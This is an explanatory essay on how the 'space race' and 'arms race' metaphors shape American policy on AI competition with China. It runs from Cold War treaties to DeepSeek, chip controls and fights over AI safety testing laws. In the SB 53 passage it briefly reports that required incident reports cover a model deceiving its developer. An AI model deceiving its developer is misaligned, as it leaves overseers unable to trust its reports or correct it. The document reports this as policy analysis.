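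### Missiles and a docking ring in the same week

The two space programmes began to cooperate more closely after Americans walked on the Moon. A NASA press release from March 1971 gives the text of an agreement to exchange lunar samples and consider joint research aims. On 24 May 1972, at a summit in Moscow, President Nixon and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, signed an agreement that included a joint crewed flight in 1975. On 26 May, Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, signed two agreements on nuclear arms.

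The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country two sites with up to 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. Each side gave up defending its whole territory. A good defence on one side would have pushed the other to build more missiles to get through it, as the security dilemma predicts. The treaty's preamble says that limiting defences would help in "curbing the race in strategic offensive arms".

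The second agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The United States accepted a lower total than the Soviet Union, with 1,054 land-based launchers against about 1,600, because it had more bombers and was ahead in putting several warheads on one missile. The Soviet Union, which had been building launchers quickly, gave up further growth in their number.

Each country monitored the other with satellites and other "national technical means" rather than on-site inspections, and promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or hide its missiles from it. A joint commission handled complaints. Satellites could count missile silos but not the warheads on each missile, which the agreement did not limit. With missile numbers frozen, the competition moved to warheads, and both countries added thousands of them.

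In the joint flight of July 1975, an Apollo spacecraft carrying three astronauts docked with a Soyuz carrying two cosmonauts. Engineers from both countries designed a docking mechanism that either craft could use. They also needed an airlock, because Apollo's cabin held low-pressure oxygen and Soyuz's held something closer to ordinary air. For this work, the Soviets showed the Americans hardware and facilities they had kept hidden in Dryden's time. The United States also gave up some exclusive knowledge, but far less secrecy. Each side could easily check the other's work, because the engineers tested the parts together and would have seen if a docking ring didn't fit.

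Apollo-Soyuz did not limit any weapons or lead to regular joint missions. American and Russian spacecraft did not dock again until 1995, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

### Why the agreements came when they did

The dates alone count against the belief that a space race makes cooperation easier. During the race to the Moon, the superpowers agreed to limit nuclear tests and keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, but their civilian space agencies did little more together than exchange data. The two countries flew a joint crewed mission only after the United States had won the race.

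Politicians had talked of an arms race throughout the 1950s but agreed on little beyond demilitarising Antarctica, so it would be wrong to conclude that such talk produces treaties. Other causes better explain the treaties' timing, though none explains all of it.

The Cuban missile crisis is the obvious explanation for the hotline, and it gave both leaders a strong reason to conclude a test ban, which negotiators had been discussing since 1958. DPLA's *The Beginnings of Cooperation* also calls the crisis a catalyst for possible cooperation in space, although the crisis at first froze the space agreement.

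Rough parity in missiles helps explain the 1972 agreements. The Soviet government had no reason to freeze its forces while it was far behind in the early 1960s, and it became more willing after it caught up. Parity cannot explain the 1963 and 1967 agreements, which came while the United States had many more nuclear weapons, or Apollo-Soyuz, which followed a clear American victory in the race to the Moon.

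In 1964, Webb predicted that a greater American lead in space would make the Soviets readier to cooperate. Supporters of firmness can fairly cite Apollo-Soyuz as evidence that he was right, but the missile freeze is harder for them to explain, because it became possible when the American lead in missiles shrank.

Reconnaissance satellites made it possible to check the 1972 arms limits, provided each side let the other's satellites pass overhead. In October 1963 Rusk already had the impression that the Soviets were "tacitly accepting" such flights, apparently because they had begun their own. The military side of the space race therefore did more for arms control than the race to the Moon.

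Détente, the general easing of tension around 1970, is the best explanation for the Moscow summit. Within three days, the summit produced agreements on both a joint space mission and missile limits, so cooperation can hardly have depended on whether the race was in space or in arms.

Secrecy fits Soviet decisions better than either metaphor does. The Soviet Union usually accepted an agreement when the other side could check it from outside, and refused when checking or taking part meant showing foreigners its territory or its rockets. This accounts for the data exchange, the partial test ban, the orbital ban and the missile freeze, as well as for the failure of a complete test ban and probably of the joint Moon landing. Apollo-Soyuz is the exception, but by 1972 the Soviet Union had less to hide, because it had lost the Moon race and the rocket that launched Soyuz was obsolete as a weapon.

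### The Wolf Amendment

American law now treats cooperation with China's space programme as a security matter. In 2011 Representative Frank Wolf added a clause to a spending bill that barred NASA from using its funds to work bilaterally with China or Chinese-owned companies unless Congress specifically authorised it. The clause also barred NASA from hosting official Chinese visitors at its facilities. Congress has kept the Wolf Amendment in later spending laws, which exempt activities that NASA certifies will not pass on sensitive technology or involve officials responsible for human rights abuses.

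The Wolf Amendment, which limits NASA's cooperation with China, goes much further than the 1963 restriction, which covered only a Moon landing. It applies to NASA, which Congress created as a civilian agency, and it covers pure science as well as rockets. In 1971, during the Vietnam War, NASA and the Soviet Academy agreed to swap Moon rocks. But in 2023 NASA had to notify Congress before researchers it funded could apply to study samples from China's Chang'e 5 mission.

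Officials have sometimes applied the rule more broadly than its text requires. In 2013 NASA turned Chinese scientists away from a conference on distant planets. Wolf objected that his amendment covered only bilateral dealings, and NASA reversed the decision.

Wolf's supporters have a reasonable case. China's armed forces play a large part in its space programme, and the technology is as dual-use as it was in Webb's day. What the amendment has achieved is less clear. China has since built its own space station. Beijing had approved plans for one in 1992, long before the amendment, although critics often present the station as a result of American exclusion.

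The amendment also covers the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which now promotes the Genesis Mission. In October 2011 Congress's audit agency found that the office had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on meetings with Chinese officials. But the Justice Department had advised the month before that Congress could not use the clause to stop the president's representatives from conducting diplomacy.

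## How Congress, the White House and think tanks describe AI competition

In the years before ChatGPT, researchers at CSET, the Georgetown centre, twice counted talk of an AI race in Washington. They found it less common and more varied than it can seem.

In the first study, published in 2020, CSET searched more than 4,000 English-language articles from 2012 to 2019, drawn from Reuters and two defence and foreign policy outlets, Defense One and Foreign Affairs. It looked for a "competition" frame, meaning any description of AI development as a race between two or more governments or companies. It also noted whether each writer or speaker was using the frame to explain the world, using it to call for change, or criticising it. Most instances were explanations, but calls for change and criticism made up a growing share. The Americans most often linked to calls for change came from technology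 companies, the Senate and the Defense Department.

In the second, much larger study, *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched 7.9 million articles published by 325 American news sources between 2012 and 2020 and compared four ways of describing AI.

| Frame | Uses, 2012–2020 | Uses in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% |
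| World without work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% |
| Economic gold rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% |
| Killer robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% |

Competition was the most common of the four, but about 97% of the 125,567 articles that mentioned AI used none of them. Many were plain financial reporting.

Much of the competition described was probably between companies. The search matched "AI" close to words such as "Sputnik", "arms race", "battle" or "rivalry", so a press release about a software firm beating its rivals could count. Three press release services supplied about 30% of the uses. Google was the most mentioned organisation, and foreign governments made up just over 1% of the organisations mentioned.

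This may explain why the competition frame peaked as a share of AI articles in 2015, two years before the Chinese plan that supposedly started American fears of an AI race. Imbrie and colleagues suggest that rhetoric hardened first among foreign policy specialists and then spread to the general press. That is possible, but the count can't confirm it because it mixes business rivalry with geopolitics. It also can't separate space race language from arms race language, since the search treated "Sputnik" and "arms race" as the same frame.

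Later research covers fewer texts more closely. *International AI Narratives Research* (Stone, 2024) examined 300,000 words by politicians, officials, companies, campaigners and others in the EU, Britain and the United States. Stone found that companies deliberately described AI as a journey and a race, while campaigners for safer and fairer AI had no consistent frame.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyzes Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 and identifies "AI nationalism" as a shared theme. This is the belief that American companies are doing necessary work by building technology that promotes the country's values and interests. One speaker warned senators against adopting China's regulations, which the speaker called harmful and state-driven. This made China an example of too much regulation, whereas opponents of regulation usually argue that America should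 not regulate AI when China has so few rules.

### One chip, four interpretations

In *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, Liu and Widder (2026) summarise their study of how people in the United States and China talked about DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model caused alarm in January 2025. They compared American government texts, Chinese state media, and discussions on Reddit and its Chinese counterpart Zhihu in the months after R1's release.

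DeepSeek trained R1 on H800 chips, which the American company Nvidia built to reduced specifications so it could sell them in China despite export controls. Each group drew a different conclusion from DeepSeek's use of these chips.

| | Official texts | Online discussion |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The controls are a chokepoint, but they leak | What happens to Nvidia's share price |
| China | The American blockade has failed | China still depends on Nvidia's CUDA software |

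Both governments could treat DeepSeek's success as support for what they already wanted. A House committee concluded that Nvidia had skirted export controls and asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore, while Chinese state media concluded that the controls only force Chinese firms to innovate.

Liu and Widder describe a cycle in which officials use claims about a race to justify spending and restrictions, then cite the results as proof of the race. This fits the dispute over chips well. They go too far when they also deny that the commentary describes a real race, because two governments can disagree about what a chip shows and still be competing. Reddit users who worried mostly about Nvidia's shares, which lost nearly $600 billion in value in a day, had not rejected the idea of a race.

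### From China's 2017 plan to the chip controls

China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 gave American advocates an official document to cite. According to *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026), the plan still appears in nearly every congressional briefing on Chinese AI.

Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer. One official later concluded that this "was just being used as a sales pitch".

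In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told senators that restricting facial recognition would leave Americans behind their Chinese competitors. A photographer captured his notes for a hearing that year, which included a reply to any proposal to split up his company. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, quotes the reply as "break up strengthens Chinese companies".

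The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created, gave the idea official standing. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and many of its members came from the industry. In 2021 it warned that China's progress "should concern all Americans". It asked for more federal research money, five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and AI companies, and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment. When the commission closed that October, Schmidt and its former director founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, the think tank that later sponsored a Gallup poll on AI. They modelled it on a Rockefeller study project from 1956.

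The race argument did not always persuade policymakers. In 2021 a lobby group for Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook claimed that new competition laws would endanger national security, and 12 former security officials signed a letter making a similar claim. Politico found that all 12 had ties to organisations funded by or linked to large technology companies. President Biden had already rejected this reasoning in an executive order that July, writing that the answer to foreign monopolies was "not the tolerance of domestic monopolization".

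In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the policy to people who first worried about anyone misusing advanced AI, then came to focus on China as an authoritarian state that might reach AGI first. Transformer names several officials who had worked at CSET, the commission or the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had earlier studied risks to human survival at Oxford. These people seem to have held the belief before they had the power to act on it, so their case looks more like sincere persuasion than salesmanship.

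### DeepSeek as a Sputnik moment

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Trump returned to office. It said training the model had cost about $6 million, against more than $100 million for some comparable American models. On 26 January the investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", according to NTD's *Trump Says China's DeepSeek a 'Wake-Up Call' for US Tech Companies*.

The phrase reached the Senate within a day. On 27 January, according to the Congressional Record, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, told colleagues that people were calling the announcement a Sputnik moment, and that this was why he had made AI a priority. In a longer speech the next day, *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*, he recalled that Sputnik "ignited the space race" and that America won. He then described a different kind of contest, in which falling behind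 on AI means falling behind "economically, militarily, scientifically, educationally, everywhere", and AGI is the ultimate goal. He asked for legislation and investment.

Others used the same event to ask for other things.

- David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said it proved Trump right to revoke Biden's executive order, which he thought had hampered American companies.
- Trump called R1 a wake-up call but also welcomed it, because cheaper methods would help American firms too. He promised to "unleash our tech companies".
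- The House committee on China used it to argue for stricter chip controls.
- Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, put the question "Was DeepSeek a 'Sputnik moment'?" to a House committee that April, and recommended action on research, energy and talent.

These requests differ, which suggests that calling DeepSeek a Sputnik moment made the subject seem urgent but left each speaker to choose the remedy.

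The comparison is also weak on the facts. The Soviet state built Sputnik, while a private company built R1. China's leaders were "seemingly surprised" by R1's success, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). They responded by inviting AI pioneers to high-level party meetings and encouraging local governments to adopt AI faster. So R1 was better evidence of what Chinese engineers could do than of what the Chinese government had planned. Schumer's fear of losing a lead was still reasonable, because the model put Chinese companies at the frontier.

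### Winning as the country "won the space race"

In May 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". He said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

The White House had by then asked companies what to include in a national AI plan. In replies quoted by Abiri, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", Anthropic warned of China's efforts to build "powerful dual-use AI systems", and Google warned of a global competition that policy would decide. According to Transformer, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its reply and brought it into every proposal, including requests for faster data centre construction and looser copyright rules for training data.

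The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, released in July 2025 with more than 90 proposed actions, opens by combining the space race and arms race metaphors. It says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will gain "broad economic and military benefits", and that America must win "just like we won the space race".

Very little in the plan resembles the space race. In the 1960s the government set a single goal, gave the job to a civilian agency and paid for it. The plan mostly relies on private companies, which it would help by removing rules, speeding up construction and promoting exports. Under the plan, winning means having the largest AI ecosystem. A country can hold that lead one year and lose it the next, so there is no equivalent of a Moon landing. Sacks described winning in terms of market share, as a world that "runs on the American technology stack".

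Even so, the comparison may have been useful to the White House. Most Americans remember the space race as a success that hurt nobody, whereas the phrase "arms race" might have raised questions about war. The hopeful account of the race also suited the companies that endorsed the plan. In a collection of endorsements published by the American Presidency Project, Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, praised the plan for its clear mission to win and its focus on AI's benefits.

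By 2026, speakers at hearings and conferences routinely described AI as a race. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing in June on "American Dominance", Republican Senator Jim Banks said that no contest mattered more than beating China in AI, because the leader would "command the high ground in military power". Quaggin (2026) reports in *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* that members of both parties supported keeping America's lead.

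In March, House Speaker Mike Johnson addressed lawmakers and technology executives at the Hill and Valley Forum. *Washington and Silicon Valley have found their common enemy* (Munis, 2026) identifies the enemy as China. NTD's *AI Race With China Raise Concerns for Washington and Silicon Valley* (2026) adds that participants agreed about the challenge but were divided over exports, investment and how to protect American technology. This is consistent with the race frame holding a coalition together without settling what it should do.

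In written testimony for an April hearing of the House China committee, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution wrote that Chinese policymakers and companies were mostly running several AI races, such as one for more efficient models, rather than a single race to AGI.

### Does the metaphor predict the request?

Theorists of framing would expect speakers who call AI competition a space race to ask for civilian research money, and those who call it an arms race to ask for defence spending, secrecy or chip controls. Speakers who just call it a "race" could be asking for almost any policy.

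| Speaker | Wording | Request | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2017 | A Chinese "Manhattan Project" | Public money for OpenAI | Partly |
| Zuckerberg, 2018 | Falling behind China | Lighter rules | No prediction |
| Security commission, 2021 | Competition with China | Research money, Pentagon spending, export controls | No prediction |
| Schumer, January 2025 | Sputnik, with military stakes | Investment and new laws | Mostly |
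| Fist, April 2025 | Sputnik, as a question | Research, energy and talent | Mostly |
| Cruz, May 2025 | Race | Lighter rules | No prediction |
| White House, July 2025 | Space race, with military benefits | Lighter rules, data centres, exports | Mostly not |
| Nvidia, 2025 | America "wins" by sharing technology | Fewer chip controls | No prediction |
| Schumer, December 2025 | Race, with chips that strengthen China's military | Stop chip sales | Yes |
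| Hegseth, 2026 | A military race in which "speed wins" | AI throughout the armed forces | Yes |

These are prominent examples rather than a random sample, so the proportions mean little. Military wording went with military requests, which is unsurprising because Pete Hegseth, as defense secretary, would talk about the armed forces whichever metaphor he preferred. Space race wording went with research spending in two cases and with deregulation in the most important one. The word "race" without "space" or "arms" appeared with nearly every kind of proposal.

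Schumer's remarks offer a slightly better test because the same speaker made two different requests. When he wanted investment, he opened with Sputnik. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its more powerful H200 chips to China in return for a 25% fee. Schumer opposed the sale in *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On Donald Trump's Reckless Decision*, saying the chips would strengthen the Chinese military, and did not mention Sputnik. His views on competition with China hadn't obviously changed in the 11 months between the two requests. He appears to have chosen the comparison to suit the request, using it for justification rather than persuasion.

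The table also suggests that speakers combine the space race and the arms race rather than choose between them. Schumer's January speech and the Action Plan each use the space race for its happy ending and military power to describe the stakes. Even the 2017 article that compared AI to the space race had a defence contractor, Booz Allen, among its sponsors. Politicians seldom use the space race metaphor on its own, so researchers studying the effects of these metaphors will have to test the combination.

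A speaker's definition of winning is a better guide to the policy they want. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* argues that if winning means military supremacy, a government should guard its best systems and worry that chips sold to third countries will reach its rival. The government should seek customers if winning means economic supremacy, because AI is then more like oil than nuclear weapons. This difference helps explain why Biden and Trump both talked of a race but chose opposite chip policies. Biden's officials feared that China would reach AGI first, whereas Trump's main advisers doubted that AGI was near. Phenomenal World (2025) describes the result as a shift from protecting America's advantage in chips to exploiting it.

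None of the ten requests is for talks with China. People who want cooperation could use the arms race frame, as supporters of nuclear treaties once did, and a few scholars come close. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two "barely controlled" AI races, one among companies and one between superpowers, and sees little sign of an arms control agreement. Supporters of cooperation far more often attack the metaphor. Babic and Wong (2026) call the AI race a misnomer. Anne Bouverot and Martin Tisné, who organised the diplomatic effort for last year's Paris AI summit, reject the race framing altogether in the Bennett School of Public Policy's anthology *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026). Verity Harding, who directs the project behind the anthology, accepts that countries will compete over AI but thinks calling it an arms race encourages nationalism and leaves less room to collaborate.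 The arms race frame therefore remains mostly untried in Washington as a way to argue for arms control.

### Who promoted the race story

Transformer's history draws on a 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues, who argue that technology companies spread the story of a race with China to get policies they wanted. Much of their evidence is about timing and money. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the armed forces, warned about China while urging a larger Pentagon AI budget. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both firms won large contracts. In January 2025 Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America "must win the AI war". Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had called for a trillion-dollar build-out to beat China, soon afterwards started an investment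 fund that bought into energy, chips and data centres.

This shows that companies promoted the story and that some profited, but not that they caused the policies. The Pentagon had its own reasons to buy AI and would probably have bought more as the technology improved.

The account works best for lighter regulation, which many companies said they wanted. It works less well for chip controls, because companies disagree about them and following the industry's wishes would not have led to a clear policy. Nvidia, which loses sales because of the controls, has opposed strengthening them, as has a trade group representing Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Anthropic supports the controls.

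Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks. The foundation also funds the centre where the article's author works as a resident journalist, and Transformer's editor co-wrote the paper. Readers may reasonably suspect sympathy for the foundation's worries about AI. But the foundation has funded people who helped to spread the race story as well as its critics. It funded CSET and RAND, which the article describes as shaping Biden's policy of containment, and once gave OpenAI $30 million.

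Many advocates also have good grounds for what they say. China's government announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they are pursuing AGI. Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund, defending chip controls in a debate reported by IT Brief New Zealand, quoted DeepSeek's chief executive saying that money had never been the company's problem but "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". It is reasonable to take a rival executive's complaint as evidence that the controls hurt. The Transformer article accepts that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns".

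The more serious part of the criticism is that this belief, even when sincere, may rest on a mistaken picture of China. Rendall and colleagues quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

### Is China in the same race?

Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim is limited to whether China is racing towards superintelligence. China can want to lead in AI without doing so, and most of the evidence concerns the difference between the two.

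China's most detailed national AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI. It aims to spread AI through industry, mainly to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The country's top economic planners have compared AI to electricity and the steam engine. The government also hasn't made a concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which Transformer regards as necessary for any serious state programme to build AGI.

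Official plans are imperfect evidence, because a government racing in secret would not announce it. Computing power is harder to hide, and the gap between the two countries is large. Chan's testimony cites an estimate that big American technology companies would invest about $650 billion in AI in 2026, whereas Alibaba planned to invest somewhat more than $50 billion. Chinese companies may well spend more if they could buy the chips, but that doesn't explain why official plans put so much weight on ordinary uses of AI.

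Chinese developers do feel that they are racing each other and American firms. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a September blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to overtake him at his own speciality within a year. Liu writes that if he slowed down, other companies' models would end his career anyway, so he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He also says he doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. Liu is one engineer, but his reasons for racing don't depend on government policy, and many people in a country can race for such reasons without a national plan.

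### No finish line, and leads that leak

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) make the fullest case that the race metaphor is wrong even if China is competing hard. They begin by arguing that AI competition has no finish line, so a country that pulls ahead gains only a temporary advantage. To make that advantage permanent, the country would have to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research or threaten it into submission. Politicians who include such actions in "winning the race" should say so, since few voters would understand the phrase that way.

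Their second argument is that knowledge leaks, so that running faster can pull the rival along. They give several routes.

- **Publication.** Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and published it in 2017. OpenAI used it to overtake Google.
- **Example.** In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI kept its methods quiet, but the release proved that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a similar model four months later.
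- **Copying.** In distillation, a developer trains a model on another model's answers. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this with more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.
- **Theft.** Private data centres are easier to break into than the government facilities that hold nuclear secrets.

The Austrian institute oiip likewise finds that open models, which anyone can download, have repeatedly come close to the most advanced models within months. It qualifies this finding with "for now" because leading companies are trying to make their models harder to copy.

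Arbel and Tokson concede that America has kept its lead in stealth aircraft for decades, and that the most advanced chip-making machines have also been hard to copy. They think these technologies differ from AI because they depend on factories and practical know-how, while AI advances spread through papers, software and people who change jobs. But the difference is smaller than they suggest, because frontier AI depends on chips made with those machines. A country could have the same ideas as its rival but lack the chips to use them at the same scale.

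The missing finish line is a good objection to the Action Plan's comparison with the Moon, but not to calling AI an arms race, because arms races have no finish line either. Arbel and Tokson describe a competition in which each country's advance prompts the other to catch up and neither can win for long, which is close to the standard definition of an arms race. They also expect talk of a race to create a security dilemma. Their essay is therefore better evidence that nobody can win an AI arms race than that no such race exists.

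### A lead that could grow

People who believe the race has a finish line usually have self-improvement in mind. If AI can do AI research, the leader's models help to build better models, which do better research, and a small lead might grow into a decisive one. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin criticises the resulting strategy, which he summarises as the United States developing AI as fast as it can and denying China as many chips as possible.

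Arbel and Tokson answered this in May 2026. They expect research to get harder as it advances, and hardware and electricity to limit progress. They argue that rivals will catch up once their own systems can improve themselves, unless self-improvement alone produces exponential growth.

A country that fears its rival's weapons may have reason to worry about a gap in AI ability even if it expects to catch up later. Suppose AI's help doubles the speed of an American company's progress, and a Chinese company six months behind on the same path gets the same doubling when it reaches the same point. The Chinese company will still be six months behind, but both will now make twice as much progress in six months, so the gap in ability at any given moment will be twice as wide.

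For the lead to become permanent, the follower would also have to be held back, perhaps because it lacks the chips to get the same speed-up or because the leader uses the wider gap to stop it. A lack of chips is the more peaceful possibility, and it explains why people who expect rapid self-improvement tend to support export controls. The newsletter ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* makes this link in criticising Anthropic, which has argued that there is "only a limited period of time" to set the terms of competition. Controls give China a reason to build its own chip industry. That hardly matters if the decisive years come soon, but if AI takes more than a decade to have a major effect, China may have the chips by then and America will have lost its main way of holding it back.

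Arbel and Tokson first object that the race is unreal. They then grant that superintelligence could bring enormous strategic advantages, but argue that building it before anyone can make it safe would be reckless, "a race toward a brick wall". Someone who thinks the race has a finish line could agree with this second objection.

Knowledge about AI may also leak more slowly in future. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that AI development was not yet as secretive as the nuclear arms race. If companies increasingly hide what they learn about automating research, AI development will become more like that race, regardless of how politicians describe it.

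## The China argument in fights over AI safety testing

People use the race frame to support almost any request, so the requests alone can't show how much it affects decisions. Disputes over particular rules are a better test. Since 2024, American officials have made six notable decisions about AI safety testing, or laws that deal with it, while others warned that caution would help China.

| Decision | Outcome | Probable role of the China argument |
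|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, September 2024 | The governor vetoed it | Small, since he gave other reasons |
| Biden's AI order, January 2025 | Trump revoked it | Small, since his party had already promised to |
| Ban on state AI laws, July 2025 | The Senate removed it from a bill | Too weak to save the ban |
| State safety laws, late 2025 | California and New York enacted them | Too weak to stop them |
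| Military AI strategy, January 2026 | The Pentagon listed testing among its "blockers" | Possibly large, though the defense secretary already wanted speed |
| Federal order on frontier models, May and June 2026 | Trump postponed it, then signed a similar one | Plausibly a short delay and a shorter review |

### A veto message without China

SB 1047's testing requirement would have applied to developers of AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to the *Los Angeles Times* article "Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley" (2024), these developers would also have had to send safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to switch their models off.

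Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm behind the website that warned of China taking the lead, had earlier written in an essay against AI safety regulation that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance" (quoted by Transformer). Other opponents worried about losing business to any rival. After the veto, the state's chamber of commerce said the bill would have put California's place as "the global hub of innovation" at risk, but did not name a rival country (CalChamber, 2024).

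Governor Gavin Newsom did not mention China when he explained his veto of SB 1047. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by how much they cost and how much computing power they required. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, he wrote, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also criticised the bill for applying strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, whether or not the use was risky.

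In a statement from his office, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that the governor was faulting it for doing both too little and too much. He has a point, but the two complaints are compatible. Someone who wants to regulate AI by how people use it will think a rule based on size misses some dangerous systems and burdens some harmless ones.

Newsom may have had reasons he didn't state. He opened by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he worried about "curtailing the very innovation" that serves the public. Having so many AI companies in his state gave him reason to listen to them, whatever China did. He also rejected the claim that California had no business regulating AI's national security implications, which would be odd if fear of a foreign rival had decided the matter. Lobbying and objections to the drafting are enough to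 explain the veto.

### Repealing Biden's order

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the main federal policy on testing. In it, the White House called for "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations of AI systems". Its firmest requirement was that developers of the most powerful models report their safety test results to the government, but the order gave officials no power to block a release.

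Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, along with dozens of Biden's other directives. Three days later he signed a replacement, and the White House called Biden's requirements onerous and a threat to "American technological leadership" (quoted in Abiri). David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said Biden had hampered American companies "without asking whether China would do the same", according to Transformer.

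Sacks was citing the success of DeepSeek's R1, which cannot have caused the repeal of Biden's executive order on AI, because Washington became alarmed about R1 only a week later. The Republican Party had promised the repeal in its July 2024 platform, complaining that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on AI. A Republican president would almost certainly have revoked the order even if DeepSeek had never existed. This is a clear case of China being used to justify a decision that had already been made.

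Sacks's question was still fair. A government that imposes a costly rule on its own companies should ask what their competitors will do. But Biden's order mostly required companies to share test results, which takes far less time than building a model.

### The attempt to block state laws

With Biden's order gone, states became the most likely source of binding rules, and companies asked Washington to block them. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that state rules could weaken the country's competitiveness and national security. Google asked for federal pre-emption of state laws on frontier models.

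In May the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. Abiri notes that supporters warned America would otherwise lose the AI arms race to China. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race. Transformer quotes the group's chief executive as saying that a patchwork of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead".

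On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had negotiated a five-year version with exemptions for some state laws, but then abandoned it, saying it could still let technology companies exploit children and creative artists. Tennessee had recently passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. Seventeen Republican governors had also objected to losing their authority over AI.

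The size of the vote exaggerates the opposition to the ban. Once the compromise had collapsed, the ban was going to fail, and even Ted Cruz, who had championed it and called for outracing China, voted to remove it. The episode does show that the China argument can lose to a local interest, since a senator could accept the argument and still want to keep a state law that protected musicians at home.

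### California tries again

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto, Newsom signed a different AI safety bill, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and protects employees who report dangers. Developers must also tell the state about serious safety incidents, which can include a model deceiving its developer even if nobody is hurt. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December.

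California's two bills make a useful comparison because the governor, the companies and the Chinese competition stayed much the same. If anything, DeepSeek had made China a more obvious threat by the time Newsom signed SB 53. The biggest change was in the text. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have imposed testing and liability. SB 53 is weaker and relies on disclosure, and Anthropic endorsed it. The drafting and softer industry opposition therefore explain the different outcomes better than the China argument does. That argument may have helped push legislators towards a milder bill, but the veto message had already given them enough reason to write one.

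The White House kept trying to limit state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that the department has since joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms. In June 2026 members of both parties circulated a draft bill that would temporarily override certain state AI laws in return for federal rules, a more modest request than a ten-year ban on state laws with no federal rules to replace them.

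### An order postponed for twelve days

In spring 2026 Anthropic limited the release of its Claude Mythos model because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. Officials worried that hackers would use such models against banks and power grids, and the White House drafted an order on testing them. Under the draft, companies could voluntarily give national security agencies access to their most advanced models up to 90 days before release.

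Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, with technology executives in attendance. He cancelled hours beforehand and gave China as his reason, telling reporters that America was ahead and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (Binkley and O'Brien, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*, 2026). He added that the order "could have been a blocker" (Nextgov, *White House postpones signing of AI executive order*, 2026).

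This is the best evidence in any of these disputes that the China argument changed a decision, because the decision-maker said so that day. But reporters found several other explanations.

- **Lobbying.** Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, called Trump to object, as did Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Semafor credits the three with persuading the White House, though Musk denied responsibility, according to The Jakarta Post's *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (2026).
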